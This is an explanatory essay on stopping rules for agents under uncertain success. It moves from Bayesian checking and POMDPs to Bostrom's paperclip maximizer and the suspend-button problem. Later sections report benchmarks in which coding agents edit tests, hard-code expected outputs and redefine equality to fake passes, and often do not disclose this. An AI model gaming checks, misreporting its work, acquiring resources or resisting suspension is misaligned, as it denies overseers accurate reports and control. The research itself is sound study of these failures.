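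Working out all the options this way shows that an agent starting at 0.5 does best to close the ticket once passes lead by two and hand it over once fails lead by one. This is Wald's test with boundaries that are unequal because an unnecessary handover costs much less than a missing refund. The average cost is $7.42 per ticket, compared with $10 for handing over every ticket unchecked.

If a wrong closure costs $5,000 instead of $50, the agent should wait for a lead of four passes. The average cost rises only to $8.67 because each additional pass divides the odds of a mistake by nine. If a wrong closure costs less than $2, the agent should close every ticket without checking, since the expected loss at a belief of 0.5 is less than the price of a check. If checks are free, comparing costs never gives the agent a reason to stop while any doubt remains.

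A check is also worth making only if it could change what the agent does. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, the value of a report depends on the odds that it would change the plan and on how good the best plan is without it. Timing therefore matters too. A driver who hears about a traffic jam before setting out can take another road, but has only poor options after reaching it. Likewise, a refund agent gains more from checking the ledger before it tells the customer the money is on its way.

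### Errors that more checking does not remove

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, that the agent knows t and f, and that G does not change. Each assumption can fail without any sign in the readings.

Suppose a check always passes finished work, so t = 1. If the work is unfinished, there is a 2 percent chance that the check cannot detect the fault and passes every time. Otherwise, it passes with probability 0.1 on each try. Unfinished work therefore passes the first check with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.8 percent. An agent that treats the readings as independent would estimate the probability of n straight passes on unfinished work as 0.118ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero, but the true probability never falls below 2 percent.

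| Passes in a row | Belief if errors were independent | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.986 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| 10 | above 0.999999 | 0.980 |

Both columns start from a belief of 0.5. Passes multiply the odds by at most 1/0.02 = 50, no matter how many the agent collects, so the correct belief never exceeds 50/51, or 0.980. From a starting belief of 0.05, the limit is 0.72.

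This changes the best decision as well as the belief. If a wrong closure costs $5,000, closing at 0.980 has an expected loss of $98, and further passes from the same check will never bring that below the $10 cost of a handover. The agent should hand the ticket over or use a different kind of check. If the second kind also has a 2 percent chance of being blind, independently of the first, the two together can raise the odds by up to a factor of 2,500.

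A wrong figure for f can be just as damaging. Suppose the designer assumes f = 0.1 and requires a lead of two, but the check passes 40 percent of unfinished work. The agent then accepts 31 percent of unfinished work instead of 1.2 percent. A lead of three reduces this only to 23 percent. If the true rate is 60 percent, requiring a larger lead increases the error because wrong readings outnumber right ones. The agent accepts 69 percent of unfinished work with a lead of two and 77 percent with a lead of three.

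A goal can also be undone after it is met. If a fraud filter reverses 3 percent of refunds after the last check, the agent's belief that the refund is in place should fall from 0.988 to 0.958 by the time it closes the ticket. If 2 percent of refunds are reversed before each new reading, the belief levels off at about 0.997 even if every reading passes, because the refund may have just been reversed and the latest reading may have missed it. No stopping rule can protect against a reversal the following week, so if the refund has to stay in the ledger, somebody has to keep checking it.

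In the opposite case, G is false at first and becomes true at some unknown time, as when a refund takes hours to post. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a problem of quickest detection. An agent takes noisy measurements of a changing system and has to decide when the system has reached a target state. It incurs a penalty for declaring this too early (a false alarm), for declaring it too late, and for each measurement. It can also choose how long to wait between measurements. The best policy is hard to compute in general, but Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which it has a simple form. Under these conditions, an agent with two actions, such as stopping and continuing, switches from one to the other at a single belief threshold, so the designer only has to find that threshold.

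### Ending a task by reaching the goal or by choosing to stop

Most agents can act to change the outcome as well as check it. The refund agent can send the request again, and the port robot can pick up a fallen container. The usual model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by six components: the possible states, the actions, the observations, the probability of each next state, the probability of each observation, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state, so it keeps a belief, which gives a probability for every state. A policy assigns an action to each belief.

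After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is proportional to

O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum covers all the old states s. T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and O is the probability of the observation in s′. The sum predicts the effect of the action, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with the reading.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. It starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise. After the robot moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities of being in cells 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot is probably in cell 4, but because any move can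 fail, it never rules out cells 1 and 2.

Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because most do both. Asking for directions delays the robot, and it learns from a crash that it has reached a dead end. The model is therefore well suited to agents whose checks have side effects.

The corridor robot is unsure of its position only until it reaches the goal, which it always recognizes. Many planners build this recognition into the task's definition. *Goal-HSVI* (Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, 2018) defines a goal POMDP as one in which every action outside the goal has a positive cost, and the agent tries to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. Once the agent enters the goal, it stays there at no further cost and receives a special observation that occurs with probability 1 in the goal and never elsewhere.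 In the terms used for success signals, t = 1 and f = 0. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen, 2012) also assumes that the end of the process is "perfectly recognized" in this family of models.

The assumption is reasonable if reaching the goal physically ends the task, as when a robot enters a charging dock that switches it off. It does not fit the refund agent, which can keep sending requests after the refund has gone through. A goal POMDP also cannot represent a false success report, because the agent can end the task only by reaching the goal.

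*Indefinite-Horizon POMDPs with Action-Based Termination* (Hansen, 2007) removed the assumption by letting the agent choose when to end the task. The cost of stopping depends on the hidden state at that moment. The agent doesn't have to observe the goal perfectly, and its plan may sometimes fail to reach it. The calculation with the $50 loss and the $10 handover is a small problem of this kind, with closing and handing over as two ways to stop.

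| | Goal POMDP | Hansen's 2007 model |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends when | the world enters a goal state | the agent chooses a stopping action |
| The agent can stop too early | no | yes, at a cost the designer sets |
| The agent can carry on after reaching the goal | no | yes, and it pays for each extra step |
| Giving up | requires a separate state that counts as an end | is a stopping action |

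In Hansen's model, it is also easy to find a policy that ends the task, because stopping at once always does, but that policy may be useless. Whether the best policy is any better depends on the penalty for a wrong stop. If the designer sets that penalty too low, the agent will close tickets without checking them.

Neither model needs a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. Discounting is popular because it keeps the total cost of an endless run finite, but Hansen (2012) warns that it can also make an endless run look better than finishing. If each step of waiting costs $1 and the discount factor is 0.9, waiting forever has a total discounted cost of $10. An agent that could finish immediately for $20 would wait forever instead.

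### Why planners cannot always find the best plan

An agent can apply a stopping rule with simple arithmetic if it has the relevant probabilities, but finding the best plan for a task with hidden states is much harder. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every probabilistic planning problem and every threshold, whether some plan succeeds with probability above the threshold.

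They adapted an older result about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of letters and change state at random after each one. No algorithm can decide in general whether some string makes such a machine end in an accepting state with a probability above a given value. A string corresponds to a plan that the agent carries out without observing anything, with the letters as its actions and the accepting states as its goal. An algorithm that could solve every planning problem could therefore also solve the string problem.

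A computer can go through longer and longer plans and calculate the success probability of each one. This search will eventually find a plan that exceeds the threshold if one exists, but otherwise it runs forever, and in general no test can determine when to give up. Madani and colleagues extended the result to approximations. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) explains that the problem remains undecidable when plans can branch on observations, because planning without observations is a special case. The undecidability also extends to POMDPs that reward the agent only for reaching an absorbing goal, since these are equivalent to such planning problems.

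The proof depends on plans having no maximum length. If the designer allows at most 20 steps, the number of plans is finite and a computer can in principle compare them all, but that number grows very quickly with the step limit. In Hansen's 2012 paper, a robot navigates a grid of 11 cells with uncertain position. After 12 rounds of the standard method, the computer needed more than 10,000 vectors (lists with one number per state) to describe the expected cost of every belief.

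Goal POMDPs are easier, as long as every action outside the goal has a positive cost and the agent can reach the goal from every state. A long detour then has a high total cost, so the planner can limit how far ahead it looks. Even so, practical algorithms could fail to stop. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) keeps a lower and an upper bound on the expected cost from each belief. It narrows the gap between them by simulating runs, always choosing the action with the lowest expected cost according to the lower bound. With discounting, the gap it tolerates grows with each simulated step, so every run ends. Without discounting, the tolerated gap stays the same, so a run may never end.

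Horák and colleagues constructed a task in which such a simulated run never ends. The agent can enter the goal at any time by taking one of two actions, at an expected cost of about 50. It can also wait, at a cost of 1, and the hidden state may then change so that one of the two actions has a low cost and the other a high cost. The agent never finds out which, so waiting gains nothing and the best policy is to finish at once. But HSVI's lower bound on the expected cost starts at 6, and at every step waiting once more still looks less costly than finishing, so the simulated agent keeps waiting forever.

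Their algorithm, Goal-HSVI, makes three changes. It calculates its first upper limit from a policy that picks actions at random, because a policy that repeats one action may never reach the goal and so have infinite cost. It cuts off simulated runs at a length that depends on the costs and the accuracy the user wants. It also records the sequences of actions and observations it has explored, so the next run does not repeat them. With these changes the two limits provably converge, which no earlier practical algorithm for goal POMDPs could guarantee.

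The cut-off can be long. The formula allows 19,900 steps if the random policy costs at most 100, each step costs at least 1, the user wants an accuracy of 1 and the algorithm's internal tolerance is 0.5. An earlier program stopped at 200 steps, which is faster but gives the wrong answer on a task that needs 201 precisely timed steps.

Maximizing the probability of ever reaching the goal brings back the harder problem. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) presents a search that handles loops and gives lower and upper limits on the best achievable probability. The lower limit provably converges to the best value under certain conditions. If the model is right, a user can stop the search at any time and know that the policy found so far succeeds with at least the probability given by the lower limit.

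### Stopping when the repairer also makes mistakes

Language-model agents often work in a loop where one model checks an answer and the same model or another revises it. Each revision can make a correct answer wrong. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule for such loops, called VRR-Stop. It can be seen as a small POMDP with action-based termination, where the hidden state is whether the current answer is correct and the agent can either repair the answer or submit it.

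Besides t and f, the model needs two rates for the repairer. Let r be the probability that a repair fixes a wrong answer and d the probability that it damages a correct one. In each round, the agent does the following:

1. It asks the checker for eight separate verdicts on the answer and updates its belief b with Bayes' rule, treating the verdicts as independent.
2. It calculates the expected gain from one more repair, (1 − b)r − bd. The first term is the chance of fixing a wrong answer, and the second is the chance of damaging a correct one.
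3. If the gain is zero or negative, it submits the answer. Otherwise it repairs the answer, predicts the new belief as b(1 − d) + (1 − b)r, and returns to the first step.

The gain is zero at b = r/(r + d), so the agent stops once its belief reaches that level. Wu and colleagues measured r = 0.42 and d = 0.02 for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on grade-school mathematics problems, which puts the level at about 0.95. They then created a stress setting by changing a number or condition in the repairer's copy of the problem while the checker still saw the original. This changed r to 0.32 and d to 0.79, which lowered the level to 0.29. An agent with a belief of 0.7 should keep repairing in the first setting and stop in the second.

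Stopping at 0.29 means only that another repair would make the answer worse on average, not that the answer is probably right. VRR-Stop always submits an answer and has no option to give up or ask for help, so the agent needs a separate rule for whether to report success.

One problem from the stress setting involves a charge that accrues every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct, but only four of its eight verdicts were passes. The repairer's copy of the problem had an interval of 17 minutes, so the repairer changed the answer to $40, which received six passes out of eight. With the measured rates, t = 0.82 and f = 0.36, and a starting belief of 0.7 that the answer is correct, four passes out of eight lower the belief to 0.27. That is just below the stopping level, so VRR-Stop would also have triggered the harmful repair. With five passes, the belief would have been 0.75 and the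 agent would have submitted the correct answer.

The rule requires estimates of the four rates. Wu and colleagues estimate r and d from up to 300 labeled pairs of answers before and after a repair. They estimate t and f without labels. They assume that the pass counts come from two groups of answers, correct and incorrect, each with its own pass rate, and find the two rates that best fit the observed counts.

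When t and f are nearly equal, this method breaks down, so they add a fallback called VRR-Guard. It keeps the best answer so far, replaces it only if a new answer gets at least five more of the eight verdicts than the kept answer, and submits the kept answer at the end. The rule needs no estimated rates, and it makes replacements rare when the checker is uninformative.

The table gives the share of correct final answers on the grade-school problems. "Altered" marks the stress setting.

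| Model and setting | t − f | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, altered | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, altered | 0.23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B, altered | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, altered | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

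VRR-Stop's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points over five fixed repairs, in the second row, comes mostly from avoiding repairs that the experiment had sabotaged. Compared with never repairing, the gain is 2.2 points, within the margin of error. In the ordinary setting, where repairs help, VRR-Stop gets most of the benefit but does slightly worse than always repairing five times. Its advantage is that the same rule works reasonably well in both settings, and a designer may not know in advance which one applies. All of these models are small and old by current standards, so the measured damage rates are weak evidence about newer agents.

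A better checker does not make repairs safe. In another test, the checker's t − f was about 0.8, but five fixed repairs still reduced the share of correct answers from 72.7 to 9.7 percent, because the repairer damaged answers regardless of the checker's verdicts.

Errors in the estimated rates matter only if they change the decision. For Mistral-7B, the estimate of f was 0.66 too low, yet VRR-Stop came within 0.3 points of the same rule with the true rates. For Qwen2.5-3B in the altered setting, VRR-Stop did 2.8 points better with the estimated rates than with the true ones. The estimate of f was again too low, so the agent treated passes as stronger evidence and stopped sooner, which happened to be the right choice.

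The error was severe for Llama-3-8B, whose checker rejected 61 percent of correct answers, while the estimate from 300 samples was 8 percent. The agent therefore treated a few rejections as strong evidence of a mistake and kept repairing correct answers. More data did not help, since the estimate from 120 samples had been closer, at 27 percent. Wu and colleagues recommend testing the checker on labeled answers first and switching to VRR-Guard if the checker can barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

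They also acknowledge that repeated verdicts on one answer may share errors. In the altered Qwen2.5-3B setting, eight independent passes would raise a belief from 0.7 to 0.9994. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the eight passes count as one, and the belief should rise only to 0.84. For such a checker, t and f must be estimated from labeled answers.

Repair rates can also change from round to round. In the ordinary setting, the chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from 42 percent in the first round to 3 percent in the fifth, presumably because the easy mistakes had already been fixed. In another experiment, a length limit cut the first answers short, and two rounds of repair raised the share of correct answers from 45 to 87 percent. From the third round on, the repairer received altered problems, and by the sixth round the share had fallen to 12 percent. VRR-Stop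 finished at 69 percent, or 72 percent when given the true first-round rates. Both results were below the 87 percent peak because rates measured in the first round could not reveal the change in the third.

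## What a maximizing agent does when success is uncertain

The refund agent stopped after two passes because a third check would have cost more than the mistake it might prevent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considered an agent whose checks cost nothing. Its only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard, and expected utility is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

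Once it has built the paperclips, this agent can use spare resources to verify that there are 32 of them and that they all meet the specification, and to correct any fault it finds. It can then repeat the tests. Each batch of tests gains less than the one before, but Bostrom argued that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, unless some other action had a higher expected utility. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the order is for exactly one million paperclips, so the agent cannot guard against a miscount by making extras, and it may still have miscounted or have a false memory of making the paperclips.

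Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to make the same argument. Mickey Mouse programs the broom to fill a cauldron, and the program picks actions with high expected scores. When the broom assigns a 99.9 percent probability to the cauldron being full, it can still raise that probability a little by fetching more water, in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares stressed that the broom floods the room because its program calculates that this is best, not because it rebels.

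### The premises

The conclusion that such an agent never halts depends on four premises:

- The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
- It is never certain that it has met its goal.
- Some available action would always make success more probable.
- That action costs the agent nothing that it values.

If all four are true, halting always has a lower expected utility than something else the agent could do.

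### Why a cap on utility does not cap the effort

The paperclip goal assigns a utility of 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility is the probability of success and can never exceed 1. A maximizer will still choose an action with a 0.9999 probability of success over one with 0.999, even though the bound makes the goal look modest.

Suppose a new batch is right with probability 0.99. The agent can inspect it with a check that has t = 0.99 and f = 0.1, and the check's errors are independent. Inspecting the batch and then doing nothing does not make success more likely. The agent's belief that the batch is right rises after a pass and falls after a fail, but its average stays at 0.99. Inspection helps only if the agent would respond to a fail, here by scrapping the batch and making a new one.

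| Passes so far | Probability of success if the agent halts | After one more check, replacing the batch if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.9988 |
| 1 | 0.99898 | 0.99979 |
| 2 | 0.99990 | 0.99990 |

In the last row, one more check would not change what the agent does. Even a fail after two passes would leave its belief at 0.991, still above the 0.99 for a new batch, so it would keep the old one. But the agent could plan two more checks and replace the batch only if both fail, which raises the probability of success to about 0.99998. As long as the errors are independent, some longer series of checks always raises that probability a little more.

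Scaling the utility down doesn't help either. If success is worth a millionth of a point instead of one point, the expected utility of every option shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

### Giving the agent certainty

A designer can remove the premise that the agent is never certain. The robots on the numbered line could be certain because their sensor errors had a strict limit. If the designer gives the paperclip maker a model in which its counter never passes a bad batch (f = 0), one pass raises the agent's belief to 1, and it gains nothing from further checks. If the counter does sometimes pass a bad batch, the agent will sometimes stop too early, and its certainty will leave it no reason to check again.

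Rounding can have the same effect by accident. The usual computer format for fractions has no number between 1 and about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, so a probability closer to 1 than that becomes exactly 1. With the figures above, this happens after 15 passes in a row. A programmer can avoid it by storing the odds instead of the probability. A system that can rewrite its own code might do the same, so it would be unwise to rely on rounding as a safety measure.

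### Putting a price on effort

Most objections concern the premise that checking has no downside for the agent. Bostrom himself limited his claim to cases with "no relevant cost to the agent", and even a tiny loss of utility from checking changes the result. Suppose that each round of checking and repair removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, starting from 1 percent. The first round raises the probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009, and so on. If each round loses the agent a millionth of the value of success, it stops after four rounds. If the loss is a million times smaller, it stops after ten.

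The agent has to value what it uses up, though. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, includes the comment "No one would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer". The bill gives the owner a reason to shut the agent down, but it affects the agent's choices only if it appears in the agent's utility function. The penalty for using resources also has to cover everything the designer cares about. A broom that is penalized for each bucket of water but not for flooding the floor will economize on buckets without regard to the flooding. Soares counted such missing terms as a separate difficulty from maximization, and a penalty on effort addresses only maximization.

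Bostrom expected resources to take less effort to obtain as technology improves. In his most extreme case, an agent builds a single self-copying space probe, which then collects resources from many star systems with no further effort from the agent. If the effort needed for each new round of checking falls fast enough, the gain from checking can outweigh it forever. He also argued that impatience would not make the agent stop. An agent that discounts the future cares less about resources it will obtain in a hundred million years, but it discounts the effort of obtaining them by the same factor.

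Another goal can give the agent a reason to stop recounting. If the agent must also make staples, every recount takes machine time away from making them. But once both orders are probably complete, the agent can spend its time checking both.

A deadline works differently, because once it passes, no action can make success more probable. If the utility depends only on whether 32 paperclips are on the table at noon, nothing the agent does at one o'clock can change it. Halting then has the same expected utility as every other action, so the designer still has to add a rule that breaks ties in favor of doing nothing. Before noon the agent still has the same reason to recount, although a short deadline makes long projects such as building factories pointless.

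### Stopping at "good enough"

A designer can change how the agent chooses without changing its goal, for instance by having it halt once its belief in success reaches 0.99. Such an agent is a satisficer, from "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing a good enough option.

The agent can halt when it is 99 percent certain without also being certain that it is 99 percent certain. The program only has to be in the right state. The instruction "if b ≥ 0.99, halt" makes the computer compare a stored number with 0.99, just as Hoare's division program compares y with r. A thermostat similarly turns off the heating at 20 degrees without first checking that it has read 20 degrees. This answers a common objection, which is that an agent that can't be certain of anything might be only 99 percent certain of its own confidence too, and would have to check its confidence, then its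 confidence in its confidence, without end.

The regress returns if the designer puts the threshold into the utility and leaves the agent a maximizer. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent's belief is at least 0.99 and 0 otherwise. The agent now tries to make its belief reach 0.99, but a memory fault could have given it a wrong record of that belief, so it has a reason to keep inspecting its memory. It can also succeed more easily by overwriting the stored number than by making paperclips.

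The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in a 2011 essay, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that an agent that can change its own program may not keep its satisficing threshold. Such an agent can turn itself into a maximizer. Because a maximizer usually achieves a higher expected utility, this change tends to meet the agent's threshold, and the satisficing rule does not penalize it.

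The essay's title is a little stronger than its argument. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and becoming a maximizer would give a success probability of 0.9999. If ordinary work would give 0.995, both options meet the threshold and the rule does not favor either. The designer could then add a preference for the option that changes least. If ordinary work would give only 0.97, becoming a maximizer is the only option that meets the threshold, so the preference makes no difference. A lower threshold makes this second case less likely, but it also makes the agent accept more unfinished work.

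Someone outside the agent can also decide when it stops. Soares imagined giving the broom a suspend button. If suspending the broom would make the cauldron less likely to be full, the broom has a reason to stop Mickey from pressing the button. The designer could make the broom's goal "be suspended" whenever someone presses the button, but then the broom has an incentive to influence whether Mickey presses it. Balancing the two goals so that they always have equal expected utility removes that incentive. However, Soares explained that the broom then acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and will accept an update that deletes the button as unused code.

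### Philosophical objections

The paperclip argument does not assume that the agent desires power. The agent gathers resources only because they let it remove a little more doubt about whether it has met its goal. *Superintelligence 12* quotes Steven Pinker's objection that stories of machines taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". That objection has little force here, because the argument doesn't depend on such a psychology.

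Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the wider case for an AI catastrophe relies on two different meanings of intelligence. A superintelligent system, by definition, outperforms people at every kind of thinking, which ought to include thinking about whether a goal is worth pursuing. Yet the paperclip maker is intelligent only in finding means to its goal. An agent with the broader kind of intelligence might notice that its thousandth recount is absurd. Bostrom limited intelligence to prediction, planning and reasoning about means, and held that almost any level of it could go with almost any goal. On this view, the agent may understand that people would find the recount absurd and still do it because it has the higher expected utility.

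The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's more general claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. He considered an agent with randomly selected desires and concluded that we should not consider it more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival, improve its mind, develop technology or acquire resources. One reply is that his models contain no action that resembles acquiring resources in the real world, where the same resources help with many different goals. Gallow did find that rational choice favors options that leave less to chance, which is why the paperclip maker keeps recounting.

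Gallow also argues that hoarding would be irrational for an agent that has to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, because stockpiling resources would only delay the milk. This argument is convincing until the milk is delivered. After that, the agent can still doubt whether it brought the right carton, and checking no longer delays the delivery.

The argument holds for a maximizer that has one open-ended goal and gives no weight to anything else. It is a useful warning against assuming that a small target makes such an agent harmless. But it does not show that capable agents will be maximizers of this kind. The language-model agents that now write code, for example, do not compute an expected utility for each possible action.

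### Painting a door to find out its color

A designer might try to remove this uncertainty by defining the goal as "the check passes". The agent reads the result of the check directly, so it can be certain of success and halt. But it may be able to make the check pass without doing the task.

Researchers in automated planning met a mild form of this problem in the 1990s. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, discussed a request to find out the color of a door. A planner could translate this as "reach a state in which the agent knows the color of the door". Looking at the door achieves that, but so does painting it blue, if painting always works. Either plan ends with the agent knowing the color, as Levesque's definition requires, but painting changes the color the person asked about.

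*Leap Before You Look*, which presents a planner called PUCCINI, describes a remedy, a "hands-off" annotation that forbids the agent to change a particular fact. If the door's color is hands-off, painting the door is no longer a valid plan, and the agent has to look at it instead.

The annotation is too strict for some requests. To carry out "Find the file currently named paper.tex and rename it to kr.tex", the agent must change the property that identifies the file. Golden and Weld's planning language therefore lets a goal refer to the value a fact had when the agent received the request. The agent has to find out which file originally had the name, and may then rename it. Painting the door also fails under this version, because it does not reveal the original color. A goal can also let the agent change a fact temporarily if it restores the original value by the end of the plan.

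Both remedies protect only what the designer thinks to list. An agent that is forbidden to change the door's color might still put a blue filter over the camera. A classical planner would not count this as finding out the color, because its model includes the filter's effect. An agent whose goal is simply "the camera reports a color" would count it as success.

### When the agent can corrupt its reward

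Tom Everitt and colleagues studied this problem in agents that learn from rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), each state s of the world has a true reward R(s), which measures what the designer wants. The agent only observes

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s))

where C_s is a corruption function that may differ from state to state. In most states it changes nothing. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the highest possible reading.

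Suppose the robot has 100 ways to spend the day. Twenty leave the house clean and have a reward of 0.9, and 79 leave it dirty and have a reward of 0.1. The sensor reports these 99 rewards correctly. The remaining option is to stand in the shower, which also leaves the house dirty, but the sensor reports a reward of 1. A robot that maximizes the observed reward stands in the shower every day.

More practice does not correct this mistake, because the sensor reads 1 every time the robot visits the shower. The robot's observations are equally consistent with a broken sensor and with the shower really being the best place to be. Everitt and colleagues proved that without assumptions about the corruption, no learning method can guarantee a good result. In the worst case, every method's shortfall from the best policy is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

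Under some assumptions, an agent can do better than choosing the option with the highest observed reward. If corrupt states are rare and good ones are common, it can choose at random among the options with high observed rewards. In the example, a robot that picks at random among options with an observed reward of at least 0.9 cleans the house on 20 days out of 21. The agent can also do better if it gets information about a state from outside that state. If a camera in the hall also reports on what happens in the shower, the agent can compare that report with the one it gets in the shower.

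The false-pass rate f also depends on whether the agent is trying to obtain the signal. Measured on ordinary mistakes, f is how often a wrong program happens to pass the tests. But an agent that can read the tests can write a wrong program designed to pass them, and for that program f is 1, however low it was for ordinary mistakes.

### Coding agents on tasks with impossible tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents do this by giving them programming tasks whose tests had been changed to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes a single expected result, so a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the specification makes it 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so f(2) must be both 4 and 5. A program that follows the specification cannot pass either version, so every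 pass is a false one.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder self-contained exercises. Each version had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks. A language model altered the tests. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues then removed every task whose altered tests accepted the original fix or no fix. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Zhong and colleagues instructed them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

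GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time, passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks it passed only 2.9 percent. Zhong and colleagues found four methods:

- The agent edited the tests, which the instructions forbade.
- It wrote code that recognized the test's input and returned the expected answer.
- It counted calls to a function, so that the same input could give different results.
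- It redefined what "equal" meant. In one task, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that it matched two contradictory values.

Some of these agents may have misunderstood the task. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 defended a change that contradicted the specification by saying it was needed for "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an invented excuse or a mistake. The benchmark measures how often a pass is false, whatever the reason.

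Making the test files read-only is the coding equivalent of "hands-off" and had the same limitation. It stopped agents from editing tests, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but the agents could still write code that recognized the test inputs. Hiding the tests cut false passes almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7 percent), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8 percent) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7 percent). Every pass was on a one-off task, and each time the agent had made its program fit the altered test. Ghosh allowed three submissions and used a different setup from Zhong and colleagues, so the two sets of figures cannot be read as a trend.

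The agents usually added the special case before honest attempts had failed repeatedly. Ghosh examined 55 false passes: the 46 above and nine from runs in which the agent saw a notice that an AI reviewer would read its transcript. In 16 of the 55, the agent put the special case into its first version of the program, before running any tests. The agents disclosed the special case every time Ghosh asked for a final report, but Sonnet and Opus did not mention it unasked in any of their 52 cases.

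Instructions and a way out made a large difference for some models:

| Change | Model and tasks | False passes before | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and call a human (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| The same option (Zhong and colleagues) | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
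| One sentence telling the agent not to special-case tests (Ghosh) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, one-off LiveCodeBench | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The option to call a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For the OpenAI models, it worked like the stopping action in Hansen's model, letting the agent end the task without passing or trying again.

Tests on ordinary projects can usually be satisfied, which makes it harder to identify when an agent has exploited them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as real users would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query.

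The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues found that, among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorized test inputs.

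Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but that label is probably too broad. An agent that builds features that fail to work together may have honestly misjudged whether it was finished. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Whatever the cause of the gap, someone deciding whether to accept a large program had only weak evidence that it worked from a perfect score on the visible tests.

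### Endless work and empty work

The paperclip maker and the test-passing agent fail in opposite ways:

| | Goal about the world | Goal about the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "There are 32 paperclips" | "The tests pass" |
| Can the agent be certain of success? | No, if its checks are noisy | Yes, if it reads the result correctly |
| Likely failure | It carries on after the goal is met | It halts without doing the task |
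| What greater ability adds | More ways to reduce a small remaining doubt | More ways to produce a pass |

An agent with a goal about the signal is guaranteed to stop only if a single pass is enough to satisfy the goal. If the agent earns a reward for every minute the signal stays on, it has a reason to keep the signal on and prevent anyone from switching it off. It then never stops, and the task still isn't done.

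Researchers have repeatedly observed coding agents exploiting tests, but the maximizer that gathers resources for endless recounts is still a thought experiment.

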